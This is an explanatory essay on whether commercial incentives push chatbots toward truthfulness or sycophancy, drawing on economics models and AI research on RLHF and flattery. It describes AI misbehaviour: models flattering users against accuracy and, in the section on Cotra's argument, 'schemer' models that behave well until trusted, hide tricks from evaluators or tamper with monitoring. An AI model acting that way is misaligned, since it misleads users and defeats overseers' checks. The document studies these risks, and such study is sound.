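# Whether commercial incentives reward truthful AI or agreeable AI

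## The worry and the terms needed to test it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are commercial products that people use for facts, help with work and advice about their lives. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast quantities of existing text. In the early 2020s, some researchers doubted that the companies selling such systems would have enough reason to make them truthful, because customers might care too little about truth or be unable to recognise it. Others worried that a system trained on human approval might learn to please people.

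Suppose a woman wants to open a café and asks a chatbot for its opinion of her business plan. The plan is weak because it needs 300 customers a day on a street with little foot traffic. The chatbot could point this out, or it could call the plan ambitious and well thought through and offer to draft the letter to the bank. The company behind the chatbot earns money when people come back, because they take out subscriptions and see advertisements. Its incentive therefore depends on which answer makes her more likely to return.

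It isn't obvious which answer would keep her as a customer. The flattering answer feels good immediately. The critical answer might protect her savings, which would give her an excellent reason to keep the product, but only if she finds out that it did. Verification, meaning the customer later learns whether the answer was right, could take a year or more here. It might never happen, since cafés with good plans also close.

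### Falsehood, flattery and friendliness

A system is truthful if every statement it makes is true, whatever it believes, and honest if it believes every statement it makes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *Truthful AI*. They prefer truthfulness as a standard partly because an outsider can check a statement against the world without first deciding what it would mean for a model to believe something. They also fear that a rule requiring only honesty would permit a system whose training had left it with convenient false beliefs.

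Their standard is deliberately narrow. It allows a system to stay silent or to mislead with true statements. The café owner could therefore be badly served without reading a false sentence, since "Your plan is clearly written" may well be true.

That case is an example of sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions, all of which must hold: the user gives a cue (she is plainly proud of the plan), the reply moves towards that cue, and in doing so it gives up something that independent judgement would have supplied, such as the remark about foot traffic. Warmth, politeness, empathy and genuine agreement do not qualify by themselves. If the plan is good, a chatbot that praises it is right. An "agreeable assistant" is one that leans towards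 agreeing with, validating or praising the user; a kind tone alone is not enough.

Warmth and sycophancy can still occur together. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning models towards a warmer manner raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by about 11 points on versions in which the user stated a belief. A company that asks only for a friendlier tone may therefore also get a less accurate model, which is a good reason to measure warmth and sycophancy separately.

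The chatbot may instead have made an ordinary error, overlooking the foot traffic because its training didn't cover how many customers a quiet street can bring. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates such errors from sycophancy by testing a model only on questions that it answers correctly when the wording is neutral. If the model then repeats a user's wrong claim, ignorance can't be the explanation. The method requires an answer key, which a business plan lacks, so a tester would need another approach, such as submitting the same plan as a stranger's work and comparing the two verdicts.

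Researchers also disagree about what to count, so two papers that both report "more sycophancy" may have measured quite different things. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates explicit praise of a person or their work from implicit affirmation, such as accepting the user's framing of a question. In the café case, "what a clever idea" is explicit praise, while drafting the bank letter without comment is implicit affirmation. The latter probably does more damage, and a test that counts compliments would miss it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) started from nine candidate facets, including hedging and excitement. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five main ways of measuring the behaviour in existing studies, and found that those studies did not examine how people perceive the replies.

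"Sycophant" is an odd word for a machine, because dictionaries define it as someone who flatters for personal advantage, and, as Batzner and colleagues point out, that presupposes a person with motives. A language model does not need income, but its maker does, so the commercial question concerns the maker's incentives.

### How ratings and money reach an answer

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company produces a new version of ChatGPT. The company takes a model that has already learned from general text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

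The scores come from several reward signals. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. To measure whether users like answers, a company can use preference data, meaning records of which of two answers people chose or of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The relative weight of the signals shapes the result, so "trained on human approval" can describe a system in which approval decides nearly everything or one in which it barely counts, and outsiders seldom know the weights.

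Techzine's *OpenAI points to revenue growth to dispel doubts about the company* lists OpenAI's sources of revenue as subscriptions for individuals and teams, usage-based fees from developers and companies, and, more recently, advertising. Each gives the company a slightly different incentive. A subscriber on a flat fee brings in nothing extra by chatting for another hour, which uses more computing power, so the company's income from her depends on whether she renews. A customer who pays by use brings in more with every request. An advertiser pays for access to people's attention.

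OpenAI's revenue has shifted quickly from consumers toward businesses. In March 2026 its finance chief said about 60% came from consumers and 40% from businesses, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. By November its president said businesses brought in the majority, as CNA's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* reports. Anthropic relies on businesses even more. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as about $3.8 billion from usage fees and $789 million from subscriptions, so usage fees made up more than four fifths.

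Advertising was still a tiny part of OpenAI's revenue in the spring of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* describes the company's plan to show advertisements to free users and subscribers to its Go tier, two years after its chief executive had called advertising a "last resort". Two months after the launch, advertising was bringing in $100 million a year. The Daily Upside puts the company's total annualized revenue in February at $25 billion, which makes the advertising share about 0.4%. The total has since doubled to $50 billion, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, which corrects a widely reported figure of $70 billion. On these figures, explaining chatbot behaviour in 2026 by advertising revenue means explaining it by a very small part of the company's income, though that part could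 grow.

Shares of revenue are a poor guide to shares of conversations, however, because people on the free tier bring in little revenue but still get answers. A company may also sell much the same models to everyone. According to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*, the Claude models run Anthropic's chatbot, its coding agent and its product for businesses. Behavior that a model learns because programmers pay for working code may carry over to its answers to the café owner, and so may behavior it learns from people who like compliments.

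Companies also watch engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The company reasons that people return to a useful product and keep subscribing to it. That may be true for many tasks, but the café owner might return for the encouragement rather than because the product is useful, and both kinds of visit would look the same in the company's records.

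Commercial pressure can affect her answer at four points. In training, the company decides how much weight to give users' ratings. Before a launch, it runs an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares what they do, and then decides whether to ship. After the launch, it controls the product's settings, including what the system remembers about a user and the instructions that accompany every conversation. It can rewrite those instructions overnight, as OpenAI did in April 2025 while withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. The last point is the purchase, when customers subscribe, renew, switch or leave.

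A thumbs-up arrives seconds after the answer, long before the café opens and any mistake can come to light, while a renewal may come after the café has closed. In a business, the employee who rates the answers is often not the manager who signs the contract, and the manager may have compared products on tests that the employee never saw. So a finding about ratings does not establish what happens to purchases, or vice versa.

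### Why a market might supply too little truth

Evans and colleagues want society to develop standards of truthfulness for AI, and they consider the objection that market competition will produce such standards unaided. They first set out the case for this objection. Customers prefer truthful systems, so companies can earn money by providing them. Companies then compete to build more truthful systems and to demonstrate that they have done so. These demonstrations make customers more aware of truthfulness and increase their demand for it, which intensifies the competition. This virtuous cycle eventually leads to high standards that most companies meet.

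They find this somewhat plausible but raise two doubts. First, the cycle needs customers who strongly prefer truth at the start, and without social norms about AI truthfulness, customers may not have that preference. Second, they think markets work best where people already expect truthfulness and use it to tell products apart. Markets can therefore support these norms, but it is doubtful that they can replace them.

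The other doubt is that even customers who do care may get less truthfulness than they would be willing to pay for. Evans and colleagues give three reasons, all familiar from economics, where formal models of sellers and buyers make them precise. First, research into making systems truthful is a public good. Rivals can use the results without paying for them, so each company has reason to wait for someone else to do the work. Second, some benefits of a truthful system go to people outside the sale, who pay nothing for them. If chatbots in general deserve trust, everybody who relies on a chatbot's statement is better off, and in the café case so is the bank. Third, consumers can't pay to avoid falsehoods that they never detect.

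The three reasons differ in strength. A company that keeps its methods secret can retain part of the return from its research, which weakens the public-good argument. Undetected falsehood looks much more serious because it breaks the cycle at its first step. A café owner who values candour above everything may still renew with the flatterer if the falsehoods go unnoticed. Personalised conversation could make detection even harder. Evans and colleagues observe elsewhere in the paper that a system might tell falsehoods to the people who know least about a subject and the truth to those who would notice, in which case experts who tested it would find nothing wrong.

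Evans and colleagues complete the argument by comparing lying to corruption. In both, they say, at least one party gains, the world at large loses, and the conduct breaks a fairly clear rule. Corruption varies a great deal between countries, and the norms against it are weak in many of them, even though one might expect customers to favour companies with little corruption and markets to drive it down as a result.

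Evans and colleagues claim only that markets do not inevitably produce high standards, and the bribery analogy supports that with one clear failure elsewhere. It is a much weaker guide to the size of the problem. In a typical bribe, both parties to the deal gain and someone outside it loses, such as an honest rival bidder. The café owner is both a party to the deal and the loser, so once she finds out, she has a motive to leave that the briber lacks. She can also switch to another chatbot right away, whereas a citizen who needs a building permit usually has only one office to go to. And a tester can put the same question to a chatbot ten thousand times, which nobody can do with an official who takes bribes. Evans and colleagues themselves expect checking AI systems to cost less than checking people.

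The analogy fits far better when a customer buys the falsehood to use on somebody else. Evans and colleagues describe a possible future in which people think it normal to use AI systems that put their owners' goals above the truth, and foolish or moralistic to buy one that refuses to lie for its owner. A shop gains when its sales chatbot exaggerates what a product can do, and the shopper loses. This is a real commercial demand for untruth, but it has nothing to do with flattering the customer who pays for the AI.

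### Why training on approval might select for pleasing answers

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, makes a different argument, about training. She asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no résumés or references and must rely on interviews and work trials it designs itself. Some applicants are "saints", who want to help. Some are "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of its instructions. Others are "schemers", who have plans of their own and behave well until they have the job. All three types can pass the child's tests.

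The child stands for the people who train a powerful model, and the hiring stands for the training. Evaluators reward actions that seem useful, including some that aren't, and training then favours models that produce more of these actions. In one of Cotra's examples, a financial adviser model earns approval when its customers appear to make a lot of money, so it learns to put them into Ponzi schemes. In another, a journalism model earns approval when many people read its articles, so it learns to invent exciting stories. Evaluators can punish such a trick when they discover it, but Cotra thinks it very unclear whether the model would then become a saint or just get better at hiding its tricks.

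Cotra is writing about future systems far more capable than today's chatbots, and she thinks sycophantic ones might tamper with the cameras that people use to check on them. Present-day evidence can test the mechanism she describes, but mostly can't test her forecast of catastrophe. In a comment under the essay, she explained that the mechanism assumes "naive" reinforcement learning from human feedback, which takes people's approval at face value. She also reports optimists' replies that a model that learns to answer honestly where people can check might go on doing so where they can't, and that developers could reward models for exposing one another's misconduct.

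The two arguments are independent. A charity that gave its chatbot away but trained it on users' ratings would still face Cotra's problem in full, and a company that never collected ratings could still find truthfulness unprofitable, as Evans and colleagues feared. The arguments connect when a company trains its AI on customers' reactions. *Truthful AI* separately warns about this practice, because training a system to win clicks could produce falsehoods optimised to win them, perhaps without its developers knowing.

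Neither work predicts that customers will ask for flattery. *Truthful AI* argues that the market will produce too little truthfulness, but this could equally take the form of careless errors that nobody paid to remove. In Cotra's argument, evaluators want good results but are fooled. It is a third claim that people prefer an agreeable assistant and would choose it over a candid one if offered both, and this claim needs its own evidence.

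### What would count as evidence

The market argument gains support if buyers who can compare two products' accuracy pay no more for the more accurate one, or if companies compete on accuracy only where customers can check it. Customers can easily check whether computer code runs, for example, but not whether advice about a marriage is right. The argument loses support if buyers pay extra for accuracy on tasks that are slow to check, when no law or custom pushes them to. Good sales of accurate coding tools would not refute it, because Evans and colleagues grant that markets create some incentive for truthfulness.

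A useful test of the claim about training is to compare the same model before and after it is trained on human ratings. Sycophancy in a finished product is weak evidence that ratings caused it, because the model could have picked up flattery from the human text it first learned from. Cotra's claim would be stronger if people often rated a pleasing wrong answer above a correct one, and if models became more sycophantic with more training on those ratings. Evidence against it would be that raters reliably chose the correct answer, or that a modest correction to the reward signal removed the sycophancy and it did not return.

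Whether users want agreement is the hardest of the three to test, because people's stated preferences (what they say they want) differ from their revealed preferences (what they choose when the choice has consequences). Hardly anyone will tell a surveyor that they would like an assistant to lie to them. Better evidence would come from a trial that gave people two equally warm and competent assistants, one of which corrected them, and recorded which one they returned to or paid for. If they stayed with the agreeable assistant even after learning how its advice had harmed them, the claim would be well supported. If they left after discovering the harm, the claim would hold only for the period before users verify the advice, and the length of that period would matter a great deal to a subscription business. The trial should also include the default model, meaning the assistant as its maker ships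 it, because people who reject a deliberately harsh critic may still want less agreement than they currently get.

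## Economic theory on when sellers please and when they inform

Long before chatbots existed, economists were modelling advisers who tell people what they want to hear. The advisers in these models are employees and newspapers, but their customers also pay for answers they can't easily check, which is the problem that worried Evans and colleagues. The models give reasons to expect advice that is distorted towards what the customer already believes. They can't show how common this distortion will be, because each result depends on assumptions about what customers want and what they later find out.

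### A worker who guesses what the boss thinks

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traces workers' conformity to the firm's need to make them work hard. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic set-up. A boss wants to know some number, such as how many customers a new branch will attract each day. An employee can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate becomes. The boss has only a rough estimate of her own, and nobody will ever learn the true number, so she has to reward the employee for coming close to her estimate.

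This works well if the employee doesn't know her estimate. Her estimate is a rough guess at the truth, so his best way to get close to it is to find the truth. But suppose his research points to 120 customers and she has let slip that she expects 200. A report near 200 now earns him a bigger bonus than an honest report of 120. She loses the information she was paying for, even though she doesn't enjoy flattery and never asked for it.

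A person who rates a chatbot's answers to questions she can't check is in much the same position as this boss. She gives higher ratings to answers that match her own view, so training on her ratings will strengthen any ability the chatbot has to infer that view. Often the chatbot doesn't need to infer it, because she has stated her opinion in the question.

Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known, whereas a boss in Prendergast's model should hide hers until the last possible moment. The post attributes this to office politics, because bosses want to look dominant and their own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. The objection has less force for chatbots, because the café owner reveals her hopes as part of her question and may not realise that revealing them affects the answer.

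In Prendergast's analysis, a firm can get more honesty from workers by giving up incentive pay, but it then gets less effort. The counterpart in AI training would be to give users' ratings less weight, which would lose some of the useful things a model learns from them. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply by showing that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, makes the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. The yes-man problem therefore depends on the payment scheme. This is encouraging for AI companies, which design their own reward signals, though a contract in an economic model is still far from a reward signal that an engineer could use.

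Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, where bad advice carries no market penalty. But a firm can lose money for many reasons, and the market corrects this one only if somebody traces the loss to the advice. The boss can't do that if she never learns the true number.

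### Readers who enjoy confirmation

The boss in Prendergast's model wants accuracy but doesn't get it. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) considers readers who also like to see their beliefs confirmed. Newspapers can confirm them without printing a false sentence, by choosing which facts to include. Suppose official figures show unemployment rising from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" above a gloomy quotation from a Harvard economist, and another can run "Turnaround in Sight" above a cheerful one from a stock-market strategist.

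In the model, a newspaper receives some data, d, adds a slant, s, and prints the result, n = d + s. The reader holds a belief, b. Her benefit from the paper is

value of news − price − c × s² − k × (n − b)²

where c measures how much she dislikes slant and k measures how much she dislikes having her belief contradicted. The report that suits her best, and for which she will therefore pay most, is

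n = (c × d + k × b) / (c + k).

This is a weighted average of the data and her belief. If k is zero, the paper prints the data unaltered. If c and k are equal, it prints the halfway point, so a café plan that deserves 4 out of 10 gets a 6 when its owner thinks it deserves an 8. A stronger taste for confirmation moves the score closer to 8 but never all the way, because even these readers dislike blatant slant.

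When all readers share the same belief, competition lowers the price of news but doesn't make it more accurate. A second newspaper enters, prints the same slanted story as the first, and drives the price down to zero (the model ignores production costs). Further entrants change neither the price nor the slant.

When readers disagree, competition can make newspapers more extreme. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly between −1 and +1. A newspaper with a monopoly aims at the middle, provided the readers aren't too far apart for one paper to serve them all. Two competing newspapers aim at −1.5 and +1.5, so both are more extreme than any reader. They move apart to avoid a price war, because similar papers have to undercut each other and can't charge as much. A single owner of both newspapers wouldn't face that competition and would keep them within the range of readers' beliefs.

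However, a reader who buys both newspapers in this polarised market can reconstruct the whole story, because each prints the facts that the other leaves out. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition alone does.

The model's conclusion is worse for chatbots because a newspaper prints one edition for everybody, while a chatbot can write a separate answer for each user. Each user is then like a market whose readers all share one belief, where competition lowers the price but doesn't change the slant. Consulting a second source also helps less. Someone who reads two newspapers slanted in the same direction learns only as much as the less slanted one prints. Similarly, a café owner who tells two chatbots how proud she is of her plan gets answers that leave out mostly the same things.

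The drive to extremes carries over less well to chatbots, because newspapers in the model go to extremes to protect their prices, and a free chatbot has no price to protect. The whole model also depends on the assumption that people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Mullainathan and Shleifer support this with psychological research showing, for example, that people remember information better when it fits their beliefs and find contrary information less credible. Readers in the model also know roughly how much slant they are getting before they buy and are satisfied with it, so finding out the truth later wouldn't send them elsewhere.

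### Customers who want only the truth

The central result of *Media Bias and Reputation*, a 2005 working paper by Gentzkow and Shapiro published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006, is that customers who care only about learning the truth may still get slanted answers from sellers who care only about profit. This happens in the model because customers can't observe how good a seller is and have to judge by what it tells them.

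If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the paper has poor information or poor judgement. Bad sources are wrong more often than good ones, so anybody who is fairly sure of the truth should think less of a source that contradicts her. A newspaper that values its reputation may therefore decide not to run such a story, even if its editors believe it.

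In an experiment that Gentzkow and Shapiro discuss, people found studies of whether the death penalty deters crime more convincing when the results supported their own view. Researchers often cite this as evidence that people like confirmation, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that we would expect the same result from people sincerely trying to judge a study's quality. Similarly, a user who gives an agreeable chatbot a high rating may enjoy agreement, or may simply think the chatbot is right.

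A simplified example after Gentzkow and Shapiro, constructed for this text, shows the incentive. A customer asks an adviser whether a claim, R, is true. Both start out thinking R is 60% likely. The adviser is either perfect and always knows the answer, or imperfect and has evidence that points the right way 75% of the time. The adviser knows its own type, but the customer thinks the two types are equally likely. The adviser earns future income in proportion to her belief that it is perfect.

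Assume for now that both types report honestly. A perfect adviser says R whenever R is true, which is 60% of the time. An imperfect adviser says R when R is true and its evidence is right (0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45) or when R is false and its evidence is wrong (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10), for a total of 55%. She forms her belief after each report by comparing these frequencies.

| The adviser says | A perfect adviser says this | An imperfect adviser says this | Her belief that the adviser is perfect |
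|---|---|---|---|
| R | 60% | 55% | 60 / (60 + 55) = 52% |
| Not R | 40% | 45% | 40 / (40 + 45) = 47% |

An imperfect adviser's evidence can point against R either because R is false and the evidence is right (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30) or because R is true and the evidence is wrong (0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15). Such evidence is therefore right two times in three, and the customer would be better off hearing it. Yet the adviser gains about five percentage points of reputation by saying R instead.

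Verification changes the sums. Suppose she learns the true answer with probability m. A correct report then raises her belief that the adviser is perfect to 100 / (100 + 75) = 57%, because perfect advisers are always right and imperfect ones are right 75% of the time. An error drops it to zero, because a perfect adviser never makes one. With evidence against R, the adviser can expect the following:

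- If it honestly says "not R", its reputation is 47.1 when she doesn't check and, on average, 2/3 × 57.1 = 38.1 when she does.
- If it says R, its reputation is 52.2 when she doesn't check and, on average, 1/3 × 57.1 = 19.0 when she does.

Pandering gains 5.1 points when she doesn't check the answer and loses 19.1 when she does. If m is the probability that she checks, honesty is the better strategy when m × 19.1 is greater than (1 − m) × 5.1, which is when m exceeds about 21%.

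Below that threshold, the adviser still won't say R every time. If imperfect advisers always said R, then "not R" would prove that an adviser was perfect, and it would become the most profitable thing to say. The adviser therefore suppresses only some of its findings against R. With no checking at all, Gentzkow and Shapiro's formula implies that it suppresses one in nine. Its overall accuracy falls only from 75% to about 73%, but the customers who need correcting bear the loss. If R is false, the chance that an imperfect adviser tells the customer so drops from 75% to 67%.

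The threshold depends heavily on how sure she is at the start. If she and the adviser both begin by thinking R is 70% likely, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 61%, because contradicting her now damages the adviser's reputation more and the adviser's evidence against R is right only 56% of the time. A rate of checking that is high enough for people with weak opinions may therefore have no effect for people with firm ones.

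The seller may also lose from pandering, because customers know that some of its answers are slanted and will pay less for them. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that if customers initially think the seller is unlikely to be perfect, a rule forcing it to report truthfully would raise its profit and leave customers no worse off. An AI company in this position would have a commercial reason to let outsiders audit its answers. That reason disappears if customers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, as Mullainathan and Shleifer assume.

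### What a rival adds

The two accounts also differ on competition. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a rival can expose a distorted report, so competition is another check on the seller. In the constructed example, suppose the customer has a 10% chance of finding the answer herself and, if she doesn't, a 15% chance of hearing it from an informed independent source. Her total chance of learning the answer is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 23.5%, just enough to make the adviser honest.

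This works only if the rival learns the truth and has a reputation of its own to protect. If one company owns all the outlets and they share a reputation, each confirms what the others have said, and adding more outlets achieves nothing. Two chatbots built on the same language model may be closer to this case than to real competition, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also consider readers who disagree with one another. Two newspapers may each serve one camp and slant towards it, or both may report honestly to a mixed readership. In their model, a newspaper with equal numbers of readers from both camps has to be honest, because what it gains by pandering to one side it loses with the other. A chatbot doesn't face this constraint, because it talks to each person in private. It can tell an optimist that the café will thrive and a pessimist that it will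 fail, and neither sees the other's answer. Testers can catch this by asking the same question from both sides, but that restores the constraint only if customers hear about the results.

Real markets offer some evidence that checking matters. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that when weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. This is weak evidence, since few people hold passionate beliefs about rain. Sport is a better test, because fans badly want their team to win and the result arrives within days. Between 1994 and 2000, relative to the betting odds, the sports editors of the *New York Times* picked the Giants more often than the average team but the Jets less often, so they didn't favour New York's teams in general. *Boston Globe* writers did favour the local Patriots more than the average team, though they favoured some other teams even more.

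Stock analysts make more optimistic forecasts for companies with volatile earnings, where errors are harder to detect. Gentzkow and Shapiro take this as support for their model, but the researcher who documented the pattern thought the analysts were trying to please companies to get private information. Gentzkow and Shapiro also find that television coverage of the 2000 presidential candidates was more even-handed in more competitive markets. These findings fit their theory, but markets differ in many ways besides how easily customers can check a report, and none of these comparisons isolates that difference.

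### Which answers get checked

Economists distinguish experience goods, such as restaurant meals, whose quality buyers learn by using them, from credence goods, whose quality buyers may never learn. A driver whose mechanic says the brakes need replacing can buy new ones, drive safely for years and still not know whether the old ones would have lasted. AI companies sell both kinds of goods through the same chatbot.

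Computer code is close to an experience good because programmers run it, and they check it far more often than the 21% in the example. But this applies only to visible faults. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year, and code that works today may be hard to maintain.

Factual lookup is harder to classify, because checking a fact is usually easy but people often ask a chatbot precisely to avoid looking it up. The result in the model depends on how often they do check, which varies from fact to fact. Someone given the wrong departure time for a train will find out at the station, but may never discover that they were given the wrong date for a medieval battle.

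Personal advice lies near the credence end. A man who leaves his wife on a chatbot's advice never learns how the marriage would have gone if he had stayed, and a café can close even if the plan behind it was good. People also tend to have firmer views about their own marriages and ambitions than about whether line 40 of a program contains a mistake, and more checking is needed to keep an adviser honest when views are firm. The theory therefore predicts that the same company could face strong incentives for accuracy in code and weak ones in advice.

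Customers may also trust a product on one kind of task because it did well on another. Someone who has watched a chatbot fix her code all week may believe what it tells her about her marriage, although its skill with code is no evidence that it is right about her marriage. A seller could then earn trust with accurate answers to questions that people check, and use that trust to pass off less truthful answers to questions that they don't. Customers can also check more often, as a business does when it tests products on questions with known answers before buying.

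### Why agreeable evidence can raise confidence

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, customers know that sellers have a reason to pander, and they allow for it. Real users may instead take a chatbot's evidence at face value. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) examine what happens to a user who does this but otherwise reasons perfectly.

They imagine a person who is trying to discover how something works and tells a chatbot her current hypothesis. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and gives her examples from the real world. As the examples accumulate, she settles on whichever hypothesis fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives her examples of what she would see if her hypothesis were true. She treats each one as new evidence and becomes more certain, even though the chatbot would have produced the same kind of example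 if her hypothesis were false.

Suppose many people start with the same evidence and each picks a hypothesis to share, with likelier hypotheses picked more often. Taken together, the examples they get back exactly match what they would have predicted from their existing beliefs, so on average their beliefs don't change. But each person moves towards the hypothesis she happened to share, so people grow more certain of different things even though the group has learned nothing.

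A constructed example shows how fast this can happen. The café owner thinks it 60% likely that a quiet street can support her café, and she asks for examples of cafés that did well on quiet streets. Suppose she thinks each example is twice as likely to turn up if her claim is true as if it is false. Her odds start at 3 to 2 and double with every example, so three examples take them to 12 to 1, or 92%. This can happen even if every café on the list is real. Her added confidence also makes it harder for any later adviser to contradict her.

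Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a classic psychological puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had three rounds to find the rule behind them. After each guess, a chatbot gave them a new sequence, and they rated their confidence as they went. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Most guesses that come to mind are narrower, such as "increases by two", and a sequence like 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the real rule. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers gave it different instructions for each of five groups.

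| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Validated the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that confirmed the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the task with no instruction on which sequences to give | 5.9% |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, and it inflated their confidence about as much. Random sequences produced five times as many discoveries.

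The experiment's evidence is weakest on the comparison that bears most directly on the theory. Participants who got confirming sequences found the rule less often than those who got contradicting ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Participants also did worse with the default chatbot than with the one told to make people feel clever, which is odd if flattery causes the harm. The default chatbot may just have continued whatever pattern the participant had named. That would still produce the biased sample that the theory describes, even if the chatbot was not trying to please. A short number game also doesn't show how people respond to a chatbot when their own money or marriage is at stake.

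### Providers with different biases

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a reader of two newspapers gets the full story because the papers slant in opposite directions. Collina, Goel and colleagues develop a related idea for AI in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026, first released in 2025). They ask whether a user can do well by consulting several providers when no provider's interests fully match hers.

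The main example is a doctor who consults AI systems about treatment. Each system aims to help patients recover but also favors its sponsor's drugs. If every drug company sponsors a system, these preferences cancel out, since a sale for one company is a lost sale for another. The average of the systems' aims then matches the doctor's aim exactly, although no single system's aim does.

The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' aims, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's own. Each provider commits to a way of conversing, much as a company does when it releases a chatbot, and the user responds knowing how each one behaves. Collina and colleagues prove that if a perfectly aligned adviser would have enabled the user to find her best action, she finds it in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider can gain by changing its behaviour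 alone. With somewhat different assumptions about the information available, she does nearly as well even if she reports her views straightforwardly and sometimes chooses imperfectly. If she evaluates all the providers and then uses only the best one, she does nearly as well without any such assumptions.

To test whether the condition is realistic, they took a prompt representing a person's values, had a language model reword it 100 times, and treated each version as a different AI provider. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best weighted mixture of the versions matched the original far better than any single version did. They found the same with film ratings and opinion poll answers. Mixtures work well here when providers err in different directions.

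Sycophancy would bias providers in the same direction. Suppose that three providers all want the café owner to choose well, but each also gains if she does what she already hoped to do, because that pleases her. Relative to their concern for her interests, this second motive has strengths of 2, 4 and 6 for the three providers. Every weighted average of these lies between 2 and 6, so none reaches zero and the condition fails. Adding more providers that lean the same way wouldn't change this. Adding one that leans against her hopes with a strength of 2 would, because an equal mixture of it and the mildest of the three averages zero. The added provider might be a poor one to rely on alone and still make the market as a whole safer.

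If the condition fails, the theorem guarantees nothing, but competition may still serve the user well. The lean could also be slight, in which case an average may come close enough to her interests for the guarantee to hold approximately. A more practical difficulty is that, to pick a single provider, the user must first work out how well she would do with each one across all the questions she might ask. A programmer with a good set of tests can come close to that, but the café owner could only test each provider's advice by opening a great many cafés.

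## What user ratings and usage data reward

The economic models predict that customers who can't check an answer will tend to reward one that agrees with them. AI companies and researchers have evidence on this from comparisons of answers, ratings, votes, and logs of who kept talking and who came back. Where these records directly measure a preference for agreement, it looks fairly small, but training can turn it into a large change in a model.

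### How training magnifies a preference

Companies usually train a second model, the preference model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. It predicts those choices by giving each answer a score, which is used as the reward.

Preference models commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

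chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time.

When the company then trains the chatbot on these rewards, it doesn't want to lose what the original model already does well. It therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the model departs from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). If training runs to completion, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

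old probability × e^(reward / w)

where w is the weight on the penalty. A small w lets the model chase reward almost freely.

Suppose a chatbot praises half of the weak business plans it sees and criticises the other half. Raters shown one answer of each kind choose the praise 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that preference implies a reward gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. If w, the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of praise by e^(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1, so the chatbot now praises about 88% of weak plans.

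The outcome depends on both the raters' lean and the weight of the penalty:

| Raters choose the praise | Praise after training, w = 1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% of the time | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 88% | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model merely reproduces the split among its raters. The weight of 0.1 is an illustration, not a figure from any company.

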